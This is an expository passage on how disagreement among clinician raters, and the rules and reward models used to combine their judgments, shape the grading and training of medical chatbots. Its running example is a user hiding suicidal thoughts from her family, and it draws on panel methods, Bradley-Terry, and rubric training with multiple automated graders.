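1. **Declare priorities.** Clinicians write down what they put first when good aims conflict, such as safety or privacy. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their frameworks before they start. But a clinician who has just declared a framework may try to live up to it, so a random half should do this after the first round of grading.
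2. **Grade everything independently.** All 150 clinicians grade all 60 responses, with a short reason and a prediction of how users would react. The cases leave out the user's country and most of her family background.
3. **Grade some responses again.** A month later, each clinician grades the 20 most disputed responses and 10 others. Five of the disputed responses are unchanged, five have a clearer criterion, five include more facts about the user, and five name her country and summarize its laws and services. The researchers rotate the versions so that about 37 clinicians see each version of each disputed response.
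4. **Discuss what remains.** Anonymous groups of three exchange written reasons about responses that are still in dispute. They do not have to agree.
5. **Test whether changes last.** Each clinician later grades a few new responses that raise the same issues.

The unchanged responses in step 3 are essential because disagreement tends to shrink on a second try even if nothing has improved. Suppose two clinicians are so unsure about a criterion that each rating is effectively a coin toss. If researchers ask them to rate again only the cases on which they disagreed, the clinicians will agree on about half of them. A researcher who had reworded the criterion in between could easily attribute this agreement to the new wording.

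The same effect makes earlier results harder to interpret. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) sorted uncertain cases by whether the item was ambiguous or the raters disagreed, then added context for ambiguity and discussion for disagreement. They tested this on judgments of word similarity and comment toxicity. In the most uncertain tenth of cases, ambiguity fell by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments, while disagreement fell by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Some of these reductions might have happened anyway. Disagreement fell about half as much for toxicity as for word similarity, perhaps because disagreements about toxicity involve values more often, but two tasks are too few to be sure.

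The results of the five-country study would point to different sources:

| Result | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| Clinicians differ from their own earlier grades about as much as from each other's | Slips or occasion noise |
| A clearer criterion reduces disagreement more than simply grading again does | Vague criterion |
| Added facts about the user reduce it more | Missing facts |
| Naming the country reduces it more | Health system or law |
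| Clinicians keep their grades and predict different outcomes | Unsettled empirical question |
| Clinicians predict similar outcomes, keep their grades after discussion, and give opposed reasons | Values or clinical framework |

A response could easily fit several rows. If a clearer criterion removed a third of the disagreement and more facts removed another third, researchers would still have to explain the last third. The study also cannot show whose predictions are right, because that would require a separate study of users.

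The clinicians' declared priorities would show whether a panel should be divided by country. Suppose that British and Indian clinicians grade alike when they share a first priority, whether privacy or safety. A panel with equal numbers from each country could then still consist almost entirely of clinicians who put safety first. If country predicts the grades even among clinicians with the same priorities, something local, such as training or experience with families, probably explains the differences. If neither country nor priorities predict the grades, but each clinician's grades are consistent, the differences are personal, and the developer would need to ask individual clinicians for their reasons.

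## What does each way of combining expert judgments do to a minority view?

A developer who understands why clinicians disagree still has to decide what to do with their judgments. An aggregation rule turns several judgments into one score, label or ranking. Suppose ten clinicians grade the chatbot's response to the young woman who is hiding her suicidal thoughts from her family. Seven give it a 5 and call it safe, and three give it a 1 and call it unsafe. The result depends on the rule:

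| Rule | Result | Effect of the three objectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.8 | They lower the grade by 1.2 points |
| Median | 5 | None |
| Majority vote | Safe | None |
| Keep only criteria that 80% accept | No criterion on the disputed point | They block the majority's criterion but cannot add their own |
| Veto | Unsafe | They decide the label |
| Weights based on estimated accuracy | Safe | They may also lose influence over other responses |
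| Scores by group | 5 and 1 | Both views stay visible, if the groups match the two sides |

### Means, medians and majority votes

Taking the mean makes sense if the differences between raters are errors that cancel out, and if the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. The three objectors lower the grade to 3.8, but a panel that gave eight 4s and two 3s would have the same mean, even though nobody on it thought the response was dangerous. Raters also have a reason to exaggerate under this method, since a clinician who thinks the response deserves a 3 can lower the result by another 0.2 points by giving it a 1.

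The median is the middle grade, or the average of the middle two on a panel of ten. Using it assumes that the middle of the panel is the best guide to the right answer, and protects the result against exaggerated or mistaken grades. If the objectors changed their grades from 1 to 4, the median would still be 5.

A majority vote works well if each rater is right more often than not and the raters make independent mistakes, and larger panels are then more likely to be right. But if 30% of a profession has a settled objection, a larger panel mainly makes it more likely that the objectors will be outvoted. A panel of three clinicians drawn at random from that profession has about a 22% chance of having a majority of objectors. With nine clinicians, the chance falls to about 10%.

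### What if one group's +5 is another group's −5?

Developers can also combine clinicians' views earlier, when they set the weights in a rubric. Suppose half the clinicians think encouraging the young woman to tell her family should earn 5 points, and the other half think it should lose 5. The average weight is 0, the same as if every clinician thought the family didn't matter.

The rubric for her case also gives 8 points for asking about a plan and 7 for a crisis service. Two responses that do both, and don't promise secrecy, would score as follows:

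| Response | Weight +5 | Weight −5 | Average of the two scores | Score with average weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages her to tell her family | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Leaves her family out | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

With the averaged weight, both responses get a perfect score, although each group of clinicians sees a serious fault in one of them. If the scores are averaged instead, the results at least show that neither response satisfies everyone. If 70% of the clinicians favored +5 and 30% favored −5, the average weight would be +2, the same as if all of them had considered involving the family mildly helpful.

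Some HealthBench rubrics contain a similar conflict. Hisada and colleagues describe a breastfeeding mother who was taking an antidepressant and felt groggy. Her rubric gave 5 points for suggesting caffeine against drowsiness and deducted 9 for recommending more caffeine while breastfeeding. The Japanese reviewers kept both concerns by adding a limit, stating that about two to three cups of coffee a day has little effect on breast milk. The same rubric also contained the medication conflict mentioned earlier, scoring the same advice both +7 and −10. There the reviewers chose one side and changed the +7 to −10.

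Weights that everyone accepts may still not have the intended effect when an automated grader gives each criterion a score rather than a yes or no. Suppose two criteria have equal weight. On the first, the grader gives responses an average of 0.95 if they include a crisis number and 0.05 if they don't. On the second, it gives them an average of 0.6 if they respect the user's privacy and 0.4 if they don't. Including the number then raises the total 4.5 times as much as respecting privacy does. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that this can distort rankings. In their main test, rescaling the criteria to have equal influence lowered the share of groups of responses ranked in exactly the right order from 75.3% to 70.3%. A minority's concern could therefore lose influence just because the grader is poor at detecting it.

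### How the panel's make-up can choose the winner

Suppose the clinicians compare three responses. Response P urges the young woman to tell her family, Q respects her wish for secrecy, and R suggests that she talk to someone she trusts. One camp gives P a 5 and Q a 1, and the other does the reverse. Each camp's ratings of R average 3.2.

| Response | Family camp | Privacy camp | Mean with equal camps | Mean with a 70–30 split |
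|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Q | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| R | 3.2 | 3.2 | **3.2** | 3.2 |

R wins when the camps are equal, although it is nobody's favorite. P wins once the family camp makes up more than 55% of the panel. With medians, P would win once that camp made up more than half.

If the camps partly follow country or profession, whoever recruits the raters may unintentionally choose the winning response. A developer could instead average the ratings within each camp and pick the response whose lowest average is highest. That rule would choose R whatever the size of the camps, but it would give a camp of two people as much power as a camp of 200.

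### Keeping only agreed criteria, or giving every rater a veto

A developer who wants to avoid taking sides can keep only the criteria that most experts accept. This assumes that the disputed criteria can safely be left out. If a criterion needs 80% support, the developer drops both "encourages the user to tell a family member", which has 70%, and "respects the user's wish to keep her family out", which has 30%. Agreement between raters will probably rise, because the developer has removed a question that divided them. But the rubric can't distinguish P from Q on the point that mattered most to both camps.

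A veto labels a response unsafe if any rater sees danger, so a single objector on a panel of ten decides the result. Using a veto means assuming that missing a real danger is much worse than rejecting a good response. If 30% of the profession objects, a random panel of three has a 66% chance of including at least one objector, and a panel of ten has a 97% chance.

Vetoes also allow one rater's mistake to block a safe response. If each rater wrongly sees danger in 2% of safe responses, a panel of ten will reject 18% of them. Requiring two objections reduces that to 1.6%, while a random panel of ten would still reject 85% of responses to which 30% of the profession objects. For a developer worried about rare dangers, that seems better than giving every rater a veto.

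Changing the number of objections required for a veto doesn't help if some clinicians think P is dangerous and others think Q is. The family camp could veto Q because it leaves a suicidal woman alone with her secret, and the privacy camp could veto P because it might expose her to a violent father. That would leave only R, and if either camp also considered R too vague to be safe, the chatbot would have no acceptable response.

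### When accuracy weighting mistakes a minority for bad raters

Some raters really are careless, and it seems wasteful to count their votes equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They were thinking of patient records, where several doctors might record the same fact differently. For safety labels, the method works roughly like this:

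1. Start with the majority's label for each response.
2. Treat those labels as true, and calculate how often each rater calls a safe response unsafe or an unsafe one safe.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each response is safe, so that raters with fewer apparent errors count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

The method can find good raters even when they are outnumbered. If three people on a panel of five label responses at random, they will rarely agree consistently with anyone. The two careful raters will agree with each other far more often, so the model will give them most of the weight.

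But it assumes that each response has one true label, that each rater's error rates are the same for every kind of response, and that raters make mistakes independently. A minority with a settled view can violate all three assumptions. Suppose our ten clinicians label 100 responses. They agree on 80 of them, 40 safe and 40 unsafe, apart from slips in 1% of ratings. The other 20 responses protect the user's privacy. The usual seven clinicians call these safe, and the other three call them unsafe.

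The model starts by labeling those 20 responses safe, as the majority did. It then estimates that the three objectors wrongly reject about a third of safe responses, compared with 1% for the other raters. One "safe" vote from a majority rater now multiplies the odds that a response is safe by 99, while the three objectors' "unsafe" votes together multiply the odds that it is unsafe by only about 25. If these four raters later split the same way on another response, the one "safe" vote would outweigh the three "unsafe" votes. The objectors would lose influence even on questions where they had always agreed with everyone else.

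A developer can look for signs of this mistake. Careless raters make scattered errors, whereas these three disagree with the majority on the same kind of response and in the same direction. The developer could show that the three are reliable elsewhere by fitting the model separately to privacy responses and other responses, or by using test cases with answers that both camps accept. Neither check would establish who is right about privacy.

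The anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder introduced the closely related cultural consensus theory in 1986. It uses agreement between people to estimate both the answers their culture shares and how well each person knows them. The "correct" answer is therefore only what that culture believes. The theory also checks whether one shared set of answers exists. As a rule of thumb, the strongest pattern of agreement should be at least three times as strong as the next. Later versions allow several groups with different answers.

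That check can miss a disagreement confined to a subset of responses. In the example, the ratio would be above 5 across all 100 responses, so the ten clinicians would count as one culture even though they disagree completely about 20 of them. A developer would have to run the check on the privacy responses alone to see the two camps.

### Does the order of the steps matter?

Suppose a response is safe only if it gives a crisis service that the user can reach and encourages her to seek human help. Three raters judge it:

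| | Reachable crisis service? | Encourages human help? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

The response is safe if the developer takes a majority vote on each criterion and derives the verdict from the results, but unsafe if the developer takes a majority vote on the raters' own verdicts. The philosophers List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Legal scholars had noticed it in courts, where most judges may find that a contract existed and most may find that the defendant's behavior would have breached it, yet most find the defendant not liable.

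Voting on each criterion separately can even pass a response that every rater would call unsafe. Suppose a response must meet three criteria, and each of three raters finds a different one missing. Each criterion would then pass by two votes to one.

Voting by criterion particularly disadvantages minorities who object for different reasons. If three of ten clinicians think the response lacks a reachable crisis service, and three others think it fails to encourage human help, each group loses its vote seven to three. The response passes, although six of the ten consider it unsafe.

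For a single yes-or-no question, majority voting has a strong claim. List and Pettit note in a companion paper that, as Kenneth May proved in 1952, it is the only rule that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, such as giving every voter equal weight. Their own theorem shows that the trouble with linked questions goes beyond majority voting. It concerns any rule that meets three conditions:

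- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts every possible combination of judgments, provided that each rater's own judgments are rational.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which rater gave which set of judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer to each question depends only on the raters' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

No such rule can guarantee a group verdict that is complete, consistent and includes everything that follows logically from its parts. The theorem applies to any group of two or more raters and any set of questions that includes two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. The two criteria and the safety verdict have this structure.

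But panels can still reach consistent verdicts if they give up one of the conditions or accept an incomplete answer:

| What the panel gives up | How it could work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Vote on the criteria and derive the verdict | The verdict may contradict most raters |
| Anonymity | Let a lead clinician decide when the votes conflict | One person's view may prevail |
| Completeness | Accept only answers with a large enough majority | Some questions get no answer |
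| Universal domain | Use majority voting only when the raters' views line up | Some panels don't qualify |

List and Pettit set the threshold for a large enough majority at more than (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of questions. Two criteria and a verdict make three questions, so each answer would need more than two-thirds of the votes, and a 70% majority would still win. With a third criterion, each answer would need more than 75%, so a 30% minority could block it.

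*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting gives consistent answers if the raters can be arranged in a row so that, on every question, all those who say yes stand on one side of all those who say no. This is possible when raters differ only in strictness. If the lenient rater accepts both criteria, the middle one accepts only the crisis service and the strict one accepts neither, a majority vote gives the middle rater's answers, which are consistent. The dilemma arises only when raters object to different things. That seems realistic for HealthBench, where physicians differed more in their standards for particular criteria than in their general strictness.

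The theorem covers only yes-or-no judgments. If all the raters use the same weights and the score is a simple weighted sum, averaging by criterion and averaging by rater give the same total. The choice between them matters once a developer adds a pass mark, clips scores at zero, or lets one serious failing decide the verdict. The theorem also doesn't show which verdict is right. When the two methods conflict, a cautious developer could send the response for review.

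### Medicine's own experience with panels

Around 1950, RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see the group's results and answer again. The rounds continue until opinions converge or stop changing much. In the 1980s, RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) adapted the method to judge when operations and other medical procedures are appropriate.

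*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes a panel, often of nine doctors, that receives a review of the evidence and hundreds of detailed patient descriptions. Each doctor privately rates the procedure for each patient from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). The panel then meets, sees the spread of ratings, discusses the disagreements and rates everything again individually. The discussion is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from disagreement caused by fatigue or misunderstanding, and the moderator doesn't push for consensus.

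A procedure is classed as appropriate if its median rating is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. But if the panel disagrees enough, the procedure is classed as uncertain whatever the median. On a panel of eight to ten doctors, the classic test for disagreement is whether at least three rate the procedure 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. If seven doctors gave a 9 and three gave a 1, the median would be 9, but the procedure would be classed as uncertain. The three dissenters could therefore keep the panel from adopting the majority's view, though they couldn't make it adopt theirs.

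A newer test would let the majority win. It measures the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, and compares it with a threshold:

**Threshold = 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance of the midpoint between those percentiles from 5)**

For the seven 9s and three 1s, the percentiles are 6.6 and 9, so the distance is 2.4. Their midpoint is 7.8, which makes the threshold 6.55. The distance is below the threshold, so the ratings don't count as disagreement and the procedure is classed as appropriate. Six 9s and four 1s would count as disagreement. Fitch and colleagues think the newer test makes more sense when most ratings are at one end of the scale. For a safety panel, the choice of test would determine whether three objectors in ten can affect the label.

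The method can also hide or exclude a minority view in other ways. "Uncertain" covers both a panel that splits between 1 and 9 and a panel that unanimously gives a 5, so a reader needs the spread of ratings to tell them apart. Fitch and colleagues also advise organizers to avoid people with "rigid views on the subject matter". That may improve the discussion, but it could exclude a minority before anyone rates anything.

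There is some evidence that these panels get medical facts right. A 1984 panel rated an operation to clear the neck arteries when only one randomized trial existed. Later trials confirmed its ratings for 44 kinds of patient and contradicted none. Panels are less dependable when there is little evidence. For example, three separate panels agreed well about coronary procedures but less well about hysterectomy. A trial also couldn't confirm a panel's view of how much a patient's privacy matters.

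### American and British panels

The panel's country can change the verdict a great deal. For *Diagnosis and Treatment of Coronary Disease*, Brook, Kosecoff and colleagues (1988) asked an American and a British panel to rate the same reasons for coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, and for bypass surgery. They then applied both sets of ratings to patients who had already had the procedures:

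| Procedure | Inappropriate by American ratings | Inappropriate by British ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Angiography, one group of patients | 17% | 42% |
| Angiography, another group | 27% | 60% |
| Bypass surgery | 13% | 35% |

The panels were not supposed to consider cost. They tended to rank the reasons in the same order, so much of the gap between them probably came from where each set its cutoff. But the British panel also put more emphasis on symptoms and on how much drug treatment a patient had already had, and its members agreed with each other less than the American panel's did. A pooled panel would have given one figure for each group of patients and hidden these differences.

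Some conclusions hold under both American and British standards. *The Appropriateness of the Use of Cardiovascular Procedures* (1993) applied criteria from each country to patients in the Trent region of England. Under both sets of criteria, doctors had performed a substantial share of the procedures for less than appropriate reasons, even though Britain used them much less than the United States.

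Profession can matter as much as country. In *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments* (2001), Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues studied 13 heart specialists from five European countries who rated 842 reasons for treatment. On the nine-point scale, surgeons rated bypass surgery about 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than cardiologists did, and angioplasty, which opens arteries without open surgery, about 0.6 to 1.2 points lower. Spanish doctors rated angioplasty higher for three of four conditions. The researchers found no clear pattern for the other countries, but with an average of only two or three doctors per country, they could easily have missed one. Still, a developer who recruits only psychiatrists, even from ten countries, may leave out a difference between professions that is larger than the difference between countries it is trying to include.

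### Reporting scores by group

Brook and colleagues could show the gap because they kept the two panels' results separate. A developer can do the same by publishing a separate score for each group of raters. For our ten clinicians, the scores would be 5 for one group and 1 for the other, instead of a single score of 3.8.

This works only if the groups match the disagreement. If clinicians in every country split 70 to 30, each country's score would be 3.8 and the dispute would stay hidden unless the developer grouped the clinicians by their priorities or published the full spread of grades.

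The developer also can't tell from separate scores which response to use. If the family camp prefers P and the privacy camp prefers Q, someone still has to choose what the chatbot will tell the young woman.

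## What does a reward model learn from experts who disagree?

Publishing a separate score for each group of clinicians shows where the groups disagree, but training a chatbot usually requires a single score for each response. A reward model trained on experts' choices learns roughly how often they prefer each response. Its scores are the same whether the experts were all slightly unsure or split into two camps with firm, opposing views. Training on these scores can then make the chatbot almost always give the kind of response that only a narrow majority preferred. Researchers have developed several ways to preserve more of the disagreement, but have tested them mostly with members of the public or simulated raters.

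### A 60–40 split

Suppose clinicians compare two responses to the young woman who is hiding her suicidal thoughts from her family. Response P urges her to tell them, and response Q respects her wish for secrecy. The Bradley-Terry model converts the gap between the two responses' scores into a probability:

**Probability of choosing P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = score of P − score of Q**

The developer looks for the scores that make the clinicians' actual choices as probable as possible. If 60% of them chose P, the best gap is the one that makes the formula equal 0.60:

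**gap = ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 0.41**

Very different groups of clinicians would produce this gap:

| Clinicians | Choose P | Fitted gap | Would give the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always prefer P and 40% always prefer Q | 60% | 0.41 | 100% |
| Everyone leans towards P and picks it 60% of the time | 60% | 0.41 | 52% |
| 20% always prefer P and 80% see no difference, so they pick at random | 60% | 0.41 | 60% |

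If each clinician makes the comparison once, the developer sees only the share who chose P and the fitted gap, which are the same in all three rows. A million more clinicians would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines this problem, including the possibility that people are forced to pick a side when they have no real preference. A "no preference" button would help in that case.

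Asking the same person twice helps with the rest. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that the usual kinds of estimator cannot use anonymous choices to recover how much raters differ, but that pairs of choices by the same person are enough. In the first group above, 60% of clinicians would choose P both times. In the second, only 36% would (0.6 × 0.6), if they judge afresh each time.

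Identifying the camps among raters takes richer data than detecting that raters differ. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that a limited number of two-way choices per person is not enough to identify people's hidden preferences, even with unlimited people, but that rankings of three or more responses are.

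### How 60% becomes 98%

A gap of 0.41 looks small, but its effect depends on how far training lets the chatbot move. Developers usually maximize the reward minus a penalty for departing from the original chatbot, and a number called β sets the strength of the penalty. Shirali and colleagues give the standard solution, which for two responses comes to:

**new odds of P over Q = original odds × e^(gap ÷ β)**

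If the original chatbot gave P and Q equally often, the trained chatbot gives P 60% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.1. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the chatbot on the choices without a separate reward model, relies on the same relationship.

This may do little harm if every clinician preferred P only slightly. But if 40% of them thought P was dangerous, the chatbot would almost never give the response they considered safe.

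### Why the most popular response can have the lowest average grade

With three or more responses, the scores can also rank them in an order that few people would expect. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a clinician's camp. The paper proves that when raters compare every pair of responses equally often, the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as a Borda count. In this version of the count, a response's total is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

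Suppose response R suggests that the young woman talk to someone she trusts, and that clinicians always choose the response they would grade higher:

| Response | Grade from family camp (60%) | Grade from privacy camp (40%) | Average grade | Comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: tell your family | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 60% | +0.27 |
| R: tell someone you trust | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 50% | 0 |
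| Q: respects secrecy | 3 | 5 | 3.8 | 40% | −0.27 |

Response P gets the highest fitted score but the lowest average grade. The privacy camp thinks P is dangerous and grades it 1, but a choice between two responses records only which one a clinician prefers, so the fitted score would be the same if the camp had graded P 3.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give that information a low score. This saves most users a little reading but could keep poorer students from being able to afford college.

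They also prove that no method can always recover the order of the average grades from choices alone. The standard method, Bradley-Terry, does recover it if hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every response. It is therefore reasonable to use Bradley-Terry when clinicians disagree because they are tired or careless, but not when they disagree because they belong to groups with different views.

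The Borda count also rewards tactical voting. If the privacy camp pretended to prefer R to Q, R would win 70% of its comparisons and overtake P, which the camp likes least.

Even the choice of other responses in the dataset can change which response scores highest. Suppose the developer starts with only P and Q, and P wins 60 to 40. The developer then adds response S, which just gives a crisis number. The family camp ranks S last, and the privacy camp ranks it below Q but above P. Q now wins 70% of its comparisons and P still wins 60%, so Q gets the higher score, although nobody has changed their mind about P and Q.

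Shirali and colleagues estimated how strongly each political group favored each answer to 1,519 questions from American opinion surveys. They found that changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the ranking of answers for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136.

Asking raters for grades instead of choices would preserve the difference between "slightly worse" and "dangerous". A model fitted to grades in the usual way predicts their average, so R would score higher in the example. But the average is only meaningful if a 1 from one clinician is about as bad as a 1 from another, and the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study used the same scales very differently.

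### Training on rubric scores

Training on a rubric avoids comparisons between responses. A common version works like this:

1. The chatbot writes several responses to the same message.
2. An automated grader scores each response with the rubric.
3. The developer subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and usually divides by how spread out the scores are.
4. Training makes the responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

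If four responses score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so training encourages the first two and discourages the others. A response that scores exactly 0.6 has no effect.

The chatbot receives no information about the experts' disagreements, because the developer has already settled them in the rubric. If conflicting weights average to zero, training doesn't push the chatbot either way on the point the experts disagreed about.

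The grader may not receive the clinicians' weights. In some versions, the grader marks each criterion separately and software adds up the points. In others, it reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) used overall ratings and gave its graders a list of criteria without weights. Each rating therefore depends on the grader's own weighting of, for example, a promise of secrecy against a missing phone number.

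One problem with scoring the criteria separately is that a grader can give much more extreme scores on some than on others. Fan and colleagues found that limiting how far a single criterion can separate two responses produced more accurate rankings than the other methods they tested. For safety, though, such a limit could weaken a justified warning about one very serious fault.

### What if two automated graders disagree?

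Liu and colleagues first trained the same small chatbot with five different graders, one at a time. The rubrics never changed, but the resulting HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339. They then developed RaRE, which combines two graders:

1. The chatbot writes eight responses to a medical question.
2. Both graders rate each response from 1 to 5. The researchers record how much probability each grader gives to every rating, and use this to calculate an expected rating and its variance.
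3. Each grader gets a confidence of 1 ÷ (1 + variance), and the reward is the average of the two expected ratings weighted by confidence.
4. If the two ratings of a response differ by more than 1.2 points, the researchers replace its reward with the average reward of the undisputed responses to that question. The disputed response then has no effect on training.

Suppose one grader is certain that a response deserves a 4, so its confidence is 1. The other thinks 2 and 4 are equally likely, which gives an expected rating of 3, a variance of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. The confidence-weighted average is 3.67, compared with an unweighted average of 3.5. If the second grader had been certain of a 2, the ratings would have differed by 2 points and the response would have dropped out.

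The table shows how chatbots trained in these ways scored on HealthBench's English conversations:

| Graders used in training | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Before training | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average, disputed responses removed | 0.347 |
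| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Plain average, disputed responses removed | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weighting | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weighting, disputed responses removed | **0.364** |

Plain averaging did worse than the better of its two graders, while the full method beat every individual grader. But the 0.307 and the 0.364 come from different pairs of graders, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much RaRE improves on averaging. GPT-4o-mini also scored the finished chatbots, and its scores could have favored those it had helped train. RaRE still came first when a model from another company regraded the responses.

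It is less clear that removing disputed responses reliably helps. With plain averaging, it helped one pair of graders, but the other pair scored 0.295, below either grader alone. On a sample of 1,000 conversations, removing about 5% of responses raised the Gemini–DeepSeek score from 0.314 to 0.330, but removing 2% lowered it to 0.273 and removing 9% lowered it to 0.301. Chance differences between training runs could easily produce such an uneven pattern. The published confidence intervals don't cover those differences, because they only account for variation in which conversations were in the test.

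All seven trained chatbots also did worse than the untrained one on conversations about clear emergencies, where safety matters most, even when their overall scores were higher. For the full version of RaRE, the score on these conversations fell from 0.381 to about 0.35.

### What happens to the disputed cases?

RaRE's graders are language models. In four further training runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model as graders, Liu and colleagues removed about a quarter of 25,600 responses. GPT-4o-mini was the more lenient grader, giving the higher rating in 99.6% of the removed cases. This pattern doesn't look like disagreement between clinicians with different values.

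The stricter grader was sometimes plainly right. One case involved a girl who refused to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the response to say clearly that her refusal should not be overridden, but the response said that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the response 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. The filter removed the response from training, so the chatbot wasn't penalized for it. Liu and colleagues warn that their filter could remove cases in which only one grader notices a safety problem. They also tried reusing the removed responses later in training, but this didn't help.

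With clinicians, the filter would favor the majority. Suppose 70% of a profession wants the chatbot to involve the young woman's family and 30% does not, and a developer asks two clinicians at random about each response. They would disagree 42% of the time, and the filter would drop those responses. When they agreed, both would hold the majority view 84% of the time, so the majority's share of the training data would rise from 70% to 84%, even though the developer only meant to remove unreliable cases. On the dropped responses, the chatbot would keep its existing behavior, which perhaps no clinician approved.

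Discarding disagreements gives a fair result in one situation. Shirali and colleagues prove that unanimous choices are enough to recover the average strength of everyone's preferences if one rater of each type judges every comparison. Suppose the family camp's score gap is 2 in favor of P and the privacy camp's is 1 in favor of Q. One clinician from each camp would agree on P about 24% of the time and on Q about 9%. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 2 − 1 = 1, so the family camp's stronger preference counts for more. But this works only because clinicians in the example sometimes choose against their camp's preference. If they never did, the camps would never agree, and no comparisons of P and Q would be left to train on.

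### Methods that keep the disagreement

| Method | What it produces | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | A range of scores for each response | Ordinary comparisons, or several grades per response |
| Separate models | A score for each rater or group | Many judgments from each, with the source recorded |
| Jury learning | The predicted verdict of a chosen panel | Many judgments per rater, plus each rater's background |
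| Max-min training | A chatbot trained for the least satisfied group | A reward model for each group, on a common scale |
| Declared framework | A score for each clinical framework | Several clinicians who declare each framework |

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. If a response beats excellent alternatives in some comparisons and loses to poor ones in others, it gets a wide range.

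The researchers tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two responses and others the less harmful. The models had no information about which criterion a rater had used. Differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in predicted scores when the researchers trained on the helpfulness data alone, and 77% when they trained on the harmlessness data alone. When they trained on both together, the figure fell to 53%, a sign that something was missing from the data.

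A developer can then be cautious and judge each response by the bottom of its range. In tests on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the best cautious version. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%.

For the young woman, this caution would work much like a veto. The ranges for P and Q would both have low bottom scores, so the chatbot would probably choose R. A wide range also doesn't show whether clinicians are divided into camps or just confused. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly avoids treating the scale it fits to preference data as a measure of annotation noise.

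*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) goes further and trains a chatbot's answers to match a measured distribution of human values, using data on that distribution for every question. This may suit a chatbot that simulates a survey. In a crisis, a chatbot trained this way could tell 70% of women in the same position to confide in their families and, purely by chance, not tell the rest.

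### A model for each group

A developer can instead train on each group's judgments separately. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained seven language models on different groups' ratings of chatbot responses to messages about gender. The raters were 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's.

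The study recruited raters from two countries, but its training experiments compared them by gender, politics and ethnicity, not by country. Raters within each group also disagreed a great deal, with an alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44, so a model of "liberal raters" still averages over many disagreements.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement. The table shows how much each reduced toxicity:

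| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

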